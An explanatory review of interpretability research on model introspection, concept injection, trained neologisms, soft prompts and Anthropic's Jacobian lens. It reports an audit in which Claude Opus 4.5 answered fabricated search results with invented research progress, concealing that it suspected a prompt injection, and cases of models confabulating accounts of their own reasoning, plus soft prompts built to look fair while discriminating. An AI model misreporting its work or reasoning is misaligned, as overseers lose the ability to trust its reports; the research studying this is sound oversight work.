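# Communicating with AI models through their internal representations, and whether their reports about themselves are faithful

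## How a language model represents things, and what a faithful self-report would be

A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, reads text and predicts what comes next by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Researchers can record these numbers and change them while the model runs. Communicating with a model through its internal representations means using these numbers, instead of text, to give it information or get information from it. Access to the numbers also lets researchers compare a model's explanation of how it reached an answer with the computation that produced the answer.

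One such comparison concerns how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the addition and found two routes running in parallel. One route works out the rough size of the sum. Components that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 feed a component for "the sum is near 92". The other route works out only the last digit. Components for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a component for "the sum ends in 5". Together the two routes give 95, the model's answer.

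The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, and it gives 95, but it doesn't describe the two routes. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but its ability to do them came from whatever internal adjustments improved its predictions, so the two skills need not be closely related. The tracing works on a substitute model built from more legible parts, and it gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so they may have missed some of the addition.

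### Tokens, activations and concept vectors

A program first splits the model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many experiments use, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to *VASAE* (2026). The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector, or list of numbers, that it learned in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers.

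The embedding then passes through this model's 32 layers. In each layer, the attention part moves information between token positions, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up the word "river" from earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector already at that position instead of overwriting it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, which *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) compares to a working memory. Each layer passes the full total to the next, not just its own contribution, as *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) notes. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

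After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one token, adds it to the text, and starts again. Reducing the vector to one token loses a good deal of information. A choice among 128,256 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while the model computes 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, or about 131,000 numbers, at that position alone. Larger models can hold more. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

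Each of these numbers typically plays a part in many unrelated jobs. Concepts correspond better to directions, which are patterns across all the numbers at once. A direction associated with one concept is called a concept vector. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) find the vector for a concept such as "ocean" by giving the model the prompt "Tell me about ocean." and recording the residual stream at the last token. They then subtract the average activation for ordinary English words in the same position. This leaves what is specific to "ocean", which they scale to length 1.

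A concept vector is useful because researchers can put it back into the model. This is injection, also called steering. If h is the activation at the chosen layer and position and v is the concept vector, Zou and colleagues replace h with

h + α‖h‖v

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and α sets the strength. Including ‖h‖ makes the push proportional to what is already there. This matters because activations vary greatly in size: in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, their average length grew by a factor of 8.8 over the five layers measured in a Llama model, and by a factor of only 3.1 in another model, GPT-J. A fixed push that drowns out everything at an early layer could be too weak to matter at a later one. Researchers can also do the opposite and remove a direction or a component, to see what depended on it. They call this ablation.

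### How far activations are a language

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the same research as the addition example, suggests that Claude has a kind of universal "language of thought". The evidence partly supports this. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, largely the same components for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a component for largeness, while other components tracked which language to answer in. Of the 27 components that the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. But only 10 of the 27 had enough influence to appear in all three traces, and the shared components pushed more directly towards English words than towards French or Chinese ones.

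Components also combine, much as words do. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "opposite" components with "synonym" components taken from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in whichever language it was using, although the replacement had to be about six times stronger than normal. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or one output language with another, and leave the rest of the computation in place. In another experiment, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its "Texas" components with "California" ones, it answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

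A model can use the same component in very different contexts. The one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was also active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal began, but this sum doesn't appear in the text. When the researchers replaced the component with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which shows that the component affected the prediction.

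But activations, unlike words in an ordinary language, do not get their meaning from convention. Training determines which direction in Claude stands for Texas, and the direction is different in another model. Vectors from two models may not even have the same number of entries. Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B uses 2,880, so a vector from one does not fit into the other without some translation. Researchers chose the label "Texas" after looking at the texts on which a component is active.

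Activations also have no speaker. A person who says "Texas" usually means to tell somebody something, whereas an activation halfway through a model is an intermediate result passed to the next layer. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) warn against the similar mistake of assuming that one state is about another merely because the two vary together. An operator who injects "ocean" changes the activations from which the model computes its next words, but does not tell the model anything about the ocean or that an injection took place.

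### Accurate, grounded and faithful

A self-report is a statement by a model about its own internal state or about why it did something. A faithful self-report is both accurate and grounded. It is accurate if it matches the state or process it describes, and grounded if that state or process causes it. Grounding requires that if the state had been different, the description would have changed accordingly (Lindsey, 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*).

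Lindsey gives an example of a report that is accurate but not grounded: a model describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is true, but the model gives it because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture, and would presumably give the same answer if somebody rebuilt it on another design. A report can also be grounded but wrong. For example, a model's stated confidence might rise and fall with some internal measure of confidence but always be 20 points too high.

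The story about carrying the 1 was a confabulation, a plausible account that does not come from the process it describes. People confabulate too, often about the reasons for their own behavior. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe a more obvious case. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. They allow that some of the other steps might loosely correspond to something in the model, but they think it far more likely that the whole list imitates how human writers talk about their work.

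Grounding is harder to establish than accuracy because a transcript alone cannot show what caused the model's report. Researchers usually test for it by changing the model's internal state and checking whether the report changes too. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes how this test can mislead. Suppose researchers train a model to take more risks, and the model then describes itself as risk-seeking. The report is accurate, and the training did cause it. But the training may have separately taught the model to take risks and to call itself a risk-taker, in which case the description does not depend on the disposition. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that straightforward training on self-reports does lead to such a bypass. Morris and Plunkett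 care about the difference because a memorized self-description may fail in situations unlike those in training, which are where an operator would most want a truthful answer.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) use these words differently in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They use "faithfulness" to mean accuracy alone, and "introspection" for reports that are also grounded. A high faithfulness score in their sense shows that the report fits the behavior, but not what caused the report.

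*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) explains privileged access with the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behavior, while other people have to go by your face or your words. The paper proposes a strict definition for language models. A model has privileged access to a quantity if an observer who sees only its input and output text cannot reliably recover that quantity, but the model can, because its internal states encode it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for such access mixed.

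### Lindsey's four criteria for introspection

Lindsey sets four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to demonstrate introspective awareness. The first two are accuracy and grounding, as described above.

He calls the third condition internality. The state must influence the description through processes inside the model, not through text the model has already written. A model injected with a concept may keep returning to it, and after a few sentences the model could infer from its own words that something is wrong. That inference can be useful, but anyone reading the same sentences could make it too.

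The fourth condition is metacognitive representation. The model must represent the state as its own before or while it reports it. Lindsey gives the example of a model that is asked what it is thinking about while being pushed towards the word "love". It may well answer "I am thinking about love", but it could have begun with "I am thinking about" because those words fit the question, and then added "love" because of the push, without registering a thought about love until the sentence was finished. Lindsey therefore suggests asking a question that the injected concept does not answer by itself, such as whether the model notices an unexpected thought. The word "love" does not lead to "yes", so a model that says "yes" after injections and "no" otherwise has presumably computed something about its own state. He regards this as only indirect evidence and says he has not demonstrated such representations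 directly.

Singh and colleagues doubt that even a reliable "yes" would be enough for introspection. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation exceeds some threshold. Its reports could be accurate and depend on the state through an internal path, yet the rule would not represent anything as its own state. For the same reason, they hold that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model that judges whether a film review is positive also relies on its hidden states, and nobody calls that introspection. Zou and colleagues are more lenient. They count detecting an internal change as introspection, provided that the report is grounded and internal and does not merely translate the change into words. The two groups disagree about what the fourth condition requires, and settling this takes evidence about the mechanism,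 since the threshold rule could also give correct answers.

### Inferring the temperature from the text

Comșa and Shanahan propose a much less demanding, "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and is causally linked to it. They take no position on consciousness and do not require direct or private access. Their view is close to that of philosophers who think people also know their own minds largely by interpreting themselves as they would interpret others.

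Comșa and Shanahan's positive example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of the next token is. At a low temperature the model nearly always takes the most likely token, and at a high one it more often takes an unlikely one. The operator chooses the setting for each conversation, so the model cannot have learned its value in training, and the model has no direct access to it. When asked directly to estimate its temperature, Gemini usually denied having one. Comșa and Shanahan then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that sentence. At 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 2, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", judged this plain and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. The temperature affected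 the report causally, through the sentence the model wrote. They add that the model could just as well produce the sentence and the reasoning in a monologue hidden from the user, much as people talk to themselves before they answer.

Lindsey's internality condition excludes this case, since the causal chain runs through written text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He reads it and correctly says that he has a fever. The fever caused his report through the thermometer reading, but he has not introspected. Song and colleagues would reserve the term "introspection" for a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation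 or less.

They also ran the experiment on four newer models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, almost regardless of the actual setting. When the models judged sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures, they did no better than chance, and no better on their own sentences than on other models'. These results show that the causal link between the temperature and the report was weak, at least in these models, and that an instruction about style could easily override it. The results do not refute Comșa and Shanahan, who offered their transcripts to illustrate a concept and did not claim that the reports were reliable.

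The philosopher Zakharova (2025) makes a different objection in *Missing the Subject*. Suppose you write a paragraph about elephants and then judge from its style whether you were anxious when you wrote it. You may be right, and your anxiety may have made the paragraph disjointed, but you could have judged a stranger's paragraph in the same way. Similarly, a model that infers its sampling temperature from its own text could use the same method on another model's text, whereas a person who feels hungry doesn't have to work out whose hunger it is.

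When Gemini's verdict is right because the temperature shaped the sentence, the report is accurate and grounded, and therefore faithful. But it is of little use to an operator, who could learn as much by giving the sentence to another model. A self-report is useful when it is faithful and also conveys something that can't be learned from the text.

### Writing, reading and asking

A person can write information into a model's internal states or read information from them. Writing means changing the numbers the model computes with, for instance by training an embedding for a new word or injecting a concept vector. Reading means recording activations and turning them into something a person can follow. One reading method, which Anthropic calls the Jacobian lens, finds for each word in the vocabulary the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later. Other methods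 train a language model to describe activations in sentences.

Asking is the easiest method because it needs only a question in ordinary words and no access to the model's internals. The answer is predicted text like any other, which is how the model in the addition study could write that it carried the 1 when it hadn't. Reading the model's internal representations exposed this confabulation. Lindsey's injection experiments combine writing with asking. He puts a known concept into the model and asks whether it notices anything.

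## Teaching a model a new word and asking it what the word means

An operator can write information into a model by adding a new word to its vocabulary and training the word's embedding until the word has the desired effect. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and AI systems need such new words, or neologisms, to understand each other.

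Their premise is that humans and machines each have concepts the other lacks, and that even a concept both seem to have, such as positive sentiment in a piece of writing, probably differs in its details. Their clearest examples come from board games. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, surprised experts with move 37 of a game it won against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, a successor program, and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world titles. So a machine can have concepts that people lack but can learn. But these programs learned largely by playing, whereas a language model learns from human writing and may end up with concepts closer to ours.

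Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that it may always be possible to describe a machine's concept in ordinary English, given enough words. But a single word is easier to use, and it combines with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new word also helps keep readers from assuming that the concept matches a human one. OpenAI, for example, found a single number inside a network that tracked the sentiment of a text and called it a "sentiment neuron", a name that encourages readers to think the network's notion of sentiment is the same as theirs.

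They also claim that a useful word is neither too detailed nor too general. Nobody has a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table, because people would hardly ever use it, and a listener learns very little from a word as general as "thing". By analogy, they expect the best vocabulary for AI to lie between a full account of every computation and a record of only inputs and outputs. This is plausible for words that people pass on to each other, since people stop using the ones that don't help. But training fits an embedding to one set of examples, whether or not anybody could reuse the result. None of their experiments compares words at different levels of detail.

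Two of their three experiments teach the model a human concept. In one, they asked Gemma, Google's open model, to guess a number from 1 to 9. Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. A new word trained on varied answers raised this chance sharply. The third experiment instead tries to capture one of Gemma's own concepts in a word. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on the best and worst of them. When they asked for "extremely" good answers, with the new word in place of "good", the answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's own scale, against 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. The word captured some of Gemma's standard, but it produced effusive writing at one end and refusals at the other, both of which English can already describe.

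### How the training works

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed the method further on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small version of Gemma. They first froze the model so that training could not alter its weights or existing embeddings. They then added one token to the vocabulary and started it with the embedding of an unrelated word. The unrelated word was "accurate" for the three new words about length and "single" for four others.

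The training data consist of 700 varied questions, each followed by a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where ~short stands for the new token. Each question has a chosen answer and a rejected one. A stronger model wrote the chosen answers, following plain instructions such as "be as concise as possible". The rejected answers show what Gemma does by default. There are three samples per question, for a total of 2,100 examples. Training changes only the new token's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as it did before when a prompt doesn't include the token.

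To state the objective, let x be the question with the new word in it, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Let p₀ be the probability that the model assigned to an answer before training, and p the probability it assigns with the current embedding. The gain of an answer y is

g(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

which is positive if the answer has become more likely. Training looks for the embedding that minimizes the average, over all examples, of

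L = −log σ(β[g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)]) − log σ(β g(y⁺))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts. The first term shrinks when the chosen answer gains more than the rejected one. On its own, it would also shrink if both answers became less likely and the rejected one merely fell further. The second term prevents this by rewarding the chosen answer for becoming more likely in its own right. (The formula in the original paper has a plus sign where the comparison with the untrained model needs a minus. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, give it with the minus.)

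Hewitt and colleagues score each word by how far it moves Gemma's answers from its ordinary ones toward the chosen ones. For the single-sentence word, Gemma's ordinary answers to the test questions average 42.9 sentences and the chosen answers average 1.2. The word would score 0% if it changed nothing and 100% if it brought Gemma's average down to 1.2. The table also gives the scores of Gemma's descriptions of the words.

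| Target behavior | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words clearly work, except the one for long answers, but it is less clear that they do anything English can't. Each target behavior began as an English instruction to the model that wrote the chosen answers. On Mistral 7B, another small open model, Park and colleagues found that a new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, while the English instruction used to produce the training data closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction closed 85.7% and the new word 69.2%.

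A behavior with no everyday name is a fairer test of the case for new vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that would be more probable under Gemini, Google's larger model, than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word, and 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples instead. The comparison is uneven because the word was trained on far more examples, but five examples in the prompt still beat the new word at producing short answers, by 92% to 74%.

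Whether a trained embedding behaves like a word in other respects depends on how it was trained. Embeddings trained in only one fixed request closed 75% of the gap in reworded requests, and 52% when a request contained two new words. Longer training on 16 phrasings, some of them negated, raised these figures to 96% and 76%. When Park and colleagues used their two words together, the score for child-friendliness fell to 23.4%. Later work reports better results. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) trains words for separate skills and finds that they combine without joint training. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains the embedding on definitions of a concept instead of sample answers. Asserting the token in an instruction encourages the behavior, and negating the token discourages it.

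### Asking for a definition

During training, the model sees the new word only in requests, never in a definition. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma what the words meant anyway, and they call its answers self-verbalizations. Sometimes they asked for a list of synonyms. They also used a questionnaire of twelve open questions, for instance about what kind of responses the word describes. For the word trained on wrong answers, one reply was that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

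A plausible definition could be a confabulation, so they check it with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the original request with the description and measure the behavior again. If "Give me a ~flattery answer" makes Gemma flatter the user, replacing ~flattery with a good description should do so too. On average, the long descriptions closed 83% of the gap and the first synonyms closed 25%. Without the single-sentence word, the average for first synonyms drops to 15%.

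Gemini-2.5-Flash, not Gemma, wrote the long descriptions. It read Gemma's answers to all twelve questions, and to nearly the same questions without the new word, and condensed them into one instruction. Gemini could therefore learn about the behavior from seeing Gemma do it. When asked to describe ~flattery responses, Gemma wrongly wrote of "a deliberate, almost robotic, and often overly formal way of speaking", but elsewhere in the questionnaire it told the user "You're simply the best". Gemini's instruction says to open with a warm compliment, and it closed 100% of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar happened with the word for using "like", because Gemma's answers about that word were full of "like".

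A first synonym is a cleaner test, because Gemma gives it before writing anything that could reveal the behavior. This satisfies Lindsey's internality condition for introspection, but the synonyms are much weaker descriptions. Many of them seem to reflect the word that training started from. The embeddings for the "like" word and the wrong-answer word both began as "single". Gemma offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" for the "like" word, and "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini" for the wrong-answer word. The short-answer word began as "accurate", and Gemma gave "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

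*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports the same problem in a model that processes both images and text. When asked directly about a learned token, the model usually described it as a space, the character whose embedding it had started from. The starting word doesn't always dominate the model's answer. Park and colleagues started from "general", but Mistral gave "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple" as synonyms for the child-friendly word. It also invented words such as "Poornessily", which Park and colleagues attribute to failed attempts to write the new token itself. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt acknowledges that he and his coauthors don't yet know under what conditions models can describe what they have learned in this way.

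### A "lack" answer

The idea of plug-in evaluation came from an early experiment with the single-sentence word. When asked for ten synonyms, Gemma produced a list that included "no", "lack" and "absence", along with a made-up etymology in which the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". The researchers at first thought "lack" was a failure too, but adding "Give me a lack answer" to the end of questions made Gemma's answers shorter. Its recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat.", and its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples.

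The effect carried over to Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that people find odd or unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model. Asking for a "record" answer left the length at 42.8 sentences, so not every odd word works. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so the transfer doesn't show that models in general would respond to "lack" in this way.

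"Lack" is arguably not so alien, because an answer that lacks things is short. Hewitt goes further and suggests that "lack" may capture something about the embedding that the researchers' own label misses, because when he asked Gemma outright for a single-sentence answer, the reply didn't have the clipped tone that both "lack" and the new word produce. Even so, someone who read only Gemma's definition would expect denials or empty answers, and would be unlikely to guess that the word stood for single-sentence answers. A description can therefore steer the model well and still mislead the person who reads it.

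This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to use such descriptions for oversight. An auditor can use plug-in evaluation to check that a description reproduces a model's behavior when used as a prompt, but not that it informs people. To check that, the auditor would have to give people the description and see whether they can predict the behavior.

### What a successful plug-in test establishes

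A description that passes moves the measured score about as far as the new word does in the requests tested, but the two may not be equivalent in other ways. The chosen examples for the wrong-answer word were factually wrong or flawed answers to the question. Gemini's description instead includes instructions to respond with a random word or a string of characters. It scored 127%, more than the word it was supposed to describe, presumably because the judge rated how wrong the answers were, and gibberish counts as wrong.

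Passing the plug-in evaluation also doesn't show where the description came from. A person who had never seen the embedding could write "answer in one sentence" and do well. Because Gemma is frozen and only the embedding is new, any systematic difference between its answers with and without the word must come from the embedding. But the embedding might have this effect without giving the model usable information about what the word does. It might make the model flatter the user, in text from which Gemini then infers flattery, or it might still resemble "single" closely enough to produce synonyms for "single". Only using information about what the word does would be anything like inspecting the embedding, and plug-in evaluation can't distinguish these cases because it tests only the description's effect afterwards. Text descriptions of activations raise a similar problem, because a second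 model may be able to reconstruct an activation from a description that isn't true.

### Reading learned prompts as text

Before anyone trained neologisms, researchers had found that a vector's effect on a model can differ from what the vector appears to mean. A continuous prompt, or soft prompt, is a short series of trained embeddings placed before the input to make a frozen model perform a task. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the obvious way to read such a prompt, replacing each vector with the vocabulary word whose embedding is nearest, can produce almost any text.

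They trained prompts for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on five classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic. To the usual loss they added a penalty:

total loss = task loss + γ × distance to the target text

The penalty, weighted by γ, measures the distance between the prompt's vectors and the embeddings of a text that the researchers picked in advance. They used 62 target texts, half of them instructions for other tasks and the rest random sentences. With γ = 0.01, the prompts typically read almost word for word like the target while losing less than about 2% of their accuracy. With a prompt that read as a line of computer code, the model graded the sentiment of film reviews about as well as it did with an unconstrained prompt. Prompts that read as the true definition of the task did no better than prompts that read as irrelevant text.

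This is possible because each word is the nearest neighbor of a region of vectors, and later layers can turn small differences within that region into large differences in behavior. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a vendor could sell a prompt for ranking job applicants whose nearest words describe a fair procedure, even though the prompt discriminates against a minority.

They built their prompts to mislead, so the result shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* replaced each trained vector with the nearest word or image fragment and kept most of the benefit. Looking up the nearest word is also different from asking the model. Still, the experiment with misleading prompts shows that a vector need not mean what its neighbors mean.

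Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, therefore trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to translate continuous prompts into written descriptions of their tasks, using prompts they had made for 539 language tasks. On new tasks, the descriptions retained 32% of the original prompts' performance when used as instructions, compared with 13% for an earlier method that needs no trained translator. They performed nearly as well as the human-written task descriptions, which suggests that much of what a continuous prompt does is hard to put into a short text.

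When the translator is wrong, its descriptions still read fluently. For example, it described a prompt for grading film reviews as one for telling invitations from requests to share a post. Its training texts only said what each task was, so it learned to name tasks but not to explain how the prompt gets the model to solve them.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* adds a control that matters for all such tests, which is to repeat the procedure without the trained tokens. The researchers trained one to three tokens to help a model find objects in unfamiliar kinds of images, such as aerial photographs. With the tokens active, they had the model describe the objects, then condensed its descriptions into an instruction. This instruction scored 12.5 on a detection scale from 0 to 100. The same procedure without the tokens produced an instruction that scored 12.2, so nearly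 all of the first instruction's score came from having the model describe the images. The tokens improved the instruction on 10 of the 20 datasets and made it worse on the other 10.

The same work also tested the learned tokens on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, without retraining them. The tokens did better than written descriptions on 18 of the 20 datasets, although one might expect a description to transfer between models better than a list of numbers fitted to one of them.

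## Reading and swapping the concepts a model is ready to put into words

The Jacobian lens finds, for each word in a model's existing vocabulary, the direction that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. An operator can use the lens to read an activation as a ranked list of words and to exchange one of those words for another. A neologism, by contrast, adds a new vector to the vocabulary, and researchers must then work out what it means to the model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed the lens at Anthropic in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

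The list can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that "ERROR" appears when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has mentioned. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the auditor gave the model fabricated search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. As the model read the fabricated results, the top words on the list included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". A prompt injection is text planted in a model's input to manipulate the model, so it had apparently taken the results for an attack, but its answer didn't mention this.

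### From an activation to a list of words

A very small change to one number in an activation passes through the remaining layers and alters the numbers in the final layer, both at the same token position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of how much each final-layer number moves per unit of change in each number of the activation. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

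The Jacobian for a single text mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with whatever that text happens to do with the concept. In a question about the capital of France, for instance, strengthening "France" should make "Paris" more likely. Gurnee and colleagues want only the general readiness, so they average over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t)

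where h(t) is the activation at position t in the chosen layer, and h(final, t′) is the final-layer activation at t′, which is either the same position or a later one. Effects peculiar to one passage mostly cancel out. Each layer has its own J, and ten passages were enough for the lens to do better than its predecessors.

Later positions matter because models often retrieve information before they need it. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model looks up "basketball" when it reaches "Jordan", although that word is very unlikely to come next. A method based only on the next word would tend to miss this lookup.

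To read an activation h, the researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Multiplying by J estimates what h contributes to the final layer, so this single matrix replaces all the layers after h. norm then rescales the result as the model would. W_U is the model's own table for turning a final-layer vector into one score per token, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The researchers read the highest-scoring tokens.

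The older logit lens leaves J out, in effect assuming that every layer represents words the way the final layer does. This is nearly true in late layers but not in earlier ones. On a question that the model answered using "Mars" as an intermediate step, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red", in successive layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but in the first 58% of the model's depth it gave only fragments such as "vah" and "valea". A third method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. It gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and skipped the steps in between. Yet the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst.

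### The J-space

The lens gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Since there are more tokens than numbers in an activation, some combination of lens vectors can reproduce any activation at all, and the combination would mean nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of vectors. The J-space is the set of all points of the form

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

where the v's are any k lens vectors and none of the c's is negative. They typically set k to 25 or less. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such point, and the rest is whatever remains after subtracting it.

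The figure of 25 comes from adding lens vectors one at a time until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. But 25 active vectors don't amount to 25 separate thoughts. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens also gave "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far ranked near the top in at least one layer, and only one or two did in any single layer.

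The J-space part accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations and is confined to some of the model's layers. The lens gives noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it gives the token the model is about to write. The readings described here come from layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model.

### Swapping two words by hand

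Researchers can steer a model by adding or subtracting a lens vector, as with any concept vector. Gurnee and colleagues more often use a swap, which exchanges the strengths of two words.

Here is a swap with invented numbers. Suppose an activation h consists of only two numbers, and the lens vectors for two sports both have length 1:

soccer = (1, 0)

rugby = (0.6, 0.8)

h = (13, 4)

The activation contains 10 units of soccer and 5 of rugby, because 10 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (13, 4). These amounts are its lens coordinates. Exchanging them gives

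5 × (1, 0) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (11, 8)

and the model continues its computation with (11, 8) instead of (13, 4). The lens ranks words by how far the activation extends along each vector. Before the swap this is 13 for soccer and 11 for rugby, and afterwards it is 11 for soccer and 13 for rugby. Of rugby's original 11, 6 came merely from the overlap between the two vectors, so the ranking scores overstate how much rugby there was.

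The general formula is

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h

The columns of V are the two lens vectors. Its pseudoinverse, V⁺, gives the coordinates c for which Vc is closest to h, and σ swaps the two coordinates. In a real model, the two vectors span a plane in a space of thousands of dimensions. The swap changes only the activation's component in that plane.

### Soccer, rugby and lightning

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens at the colon just before the answer, and the model then wrote it. When they replaced the soccer concept with rugby at every token position, the model wrote "Rugby". They repeated the experiment in fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, each time choosing a replacement that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. After the swap, the replacement was among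 its five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

They tested whether the J-space has a special role or any representation of rugby would work. They made ordinary concept vectors, much as Zou and colleagues did for "ocean", and split each one into its J-space part, made of 16 lens vectors, and the rest. The J-space part accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping with this part alone put the replacement in the top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when swapping with the rest.

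In a further control, the researchers clamped the relevant lens coordinates, holding them at their values from an undisturbed run. The effect of the rest then fell from 5% to zero, so even this small effect had apparently passed through the J-space. However, all the changes were scaled to the same size. A part with 6 or 7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so the researchers had to stretch it. The comparison shows that the J-space directions are much more effective for their size, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

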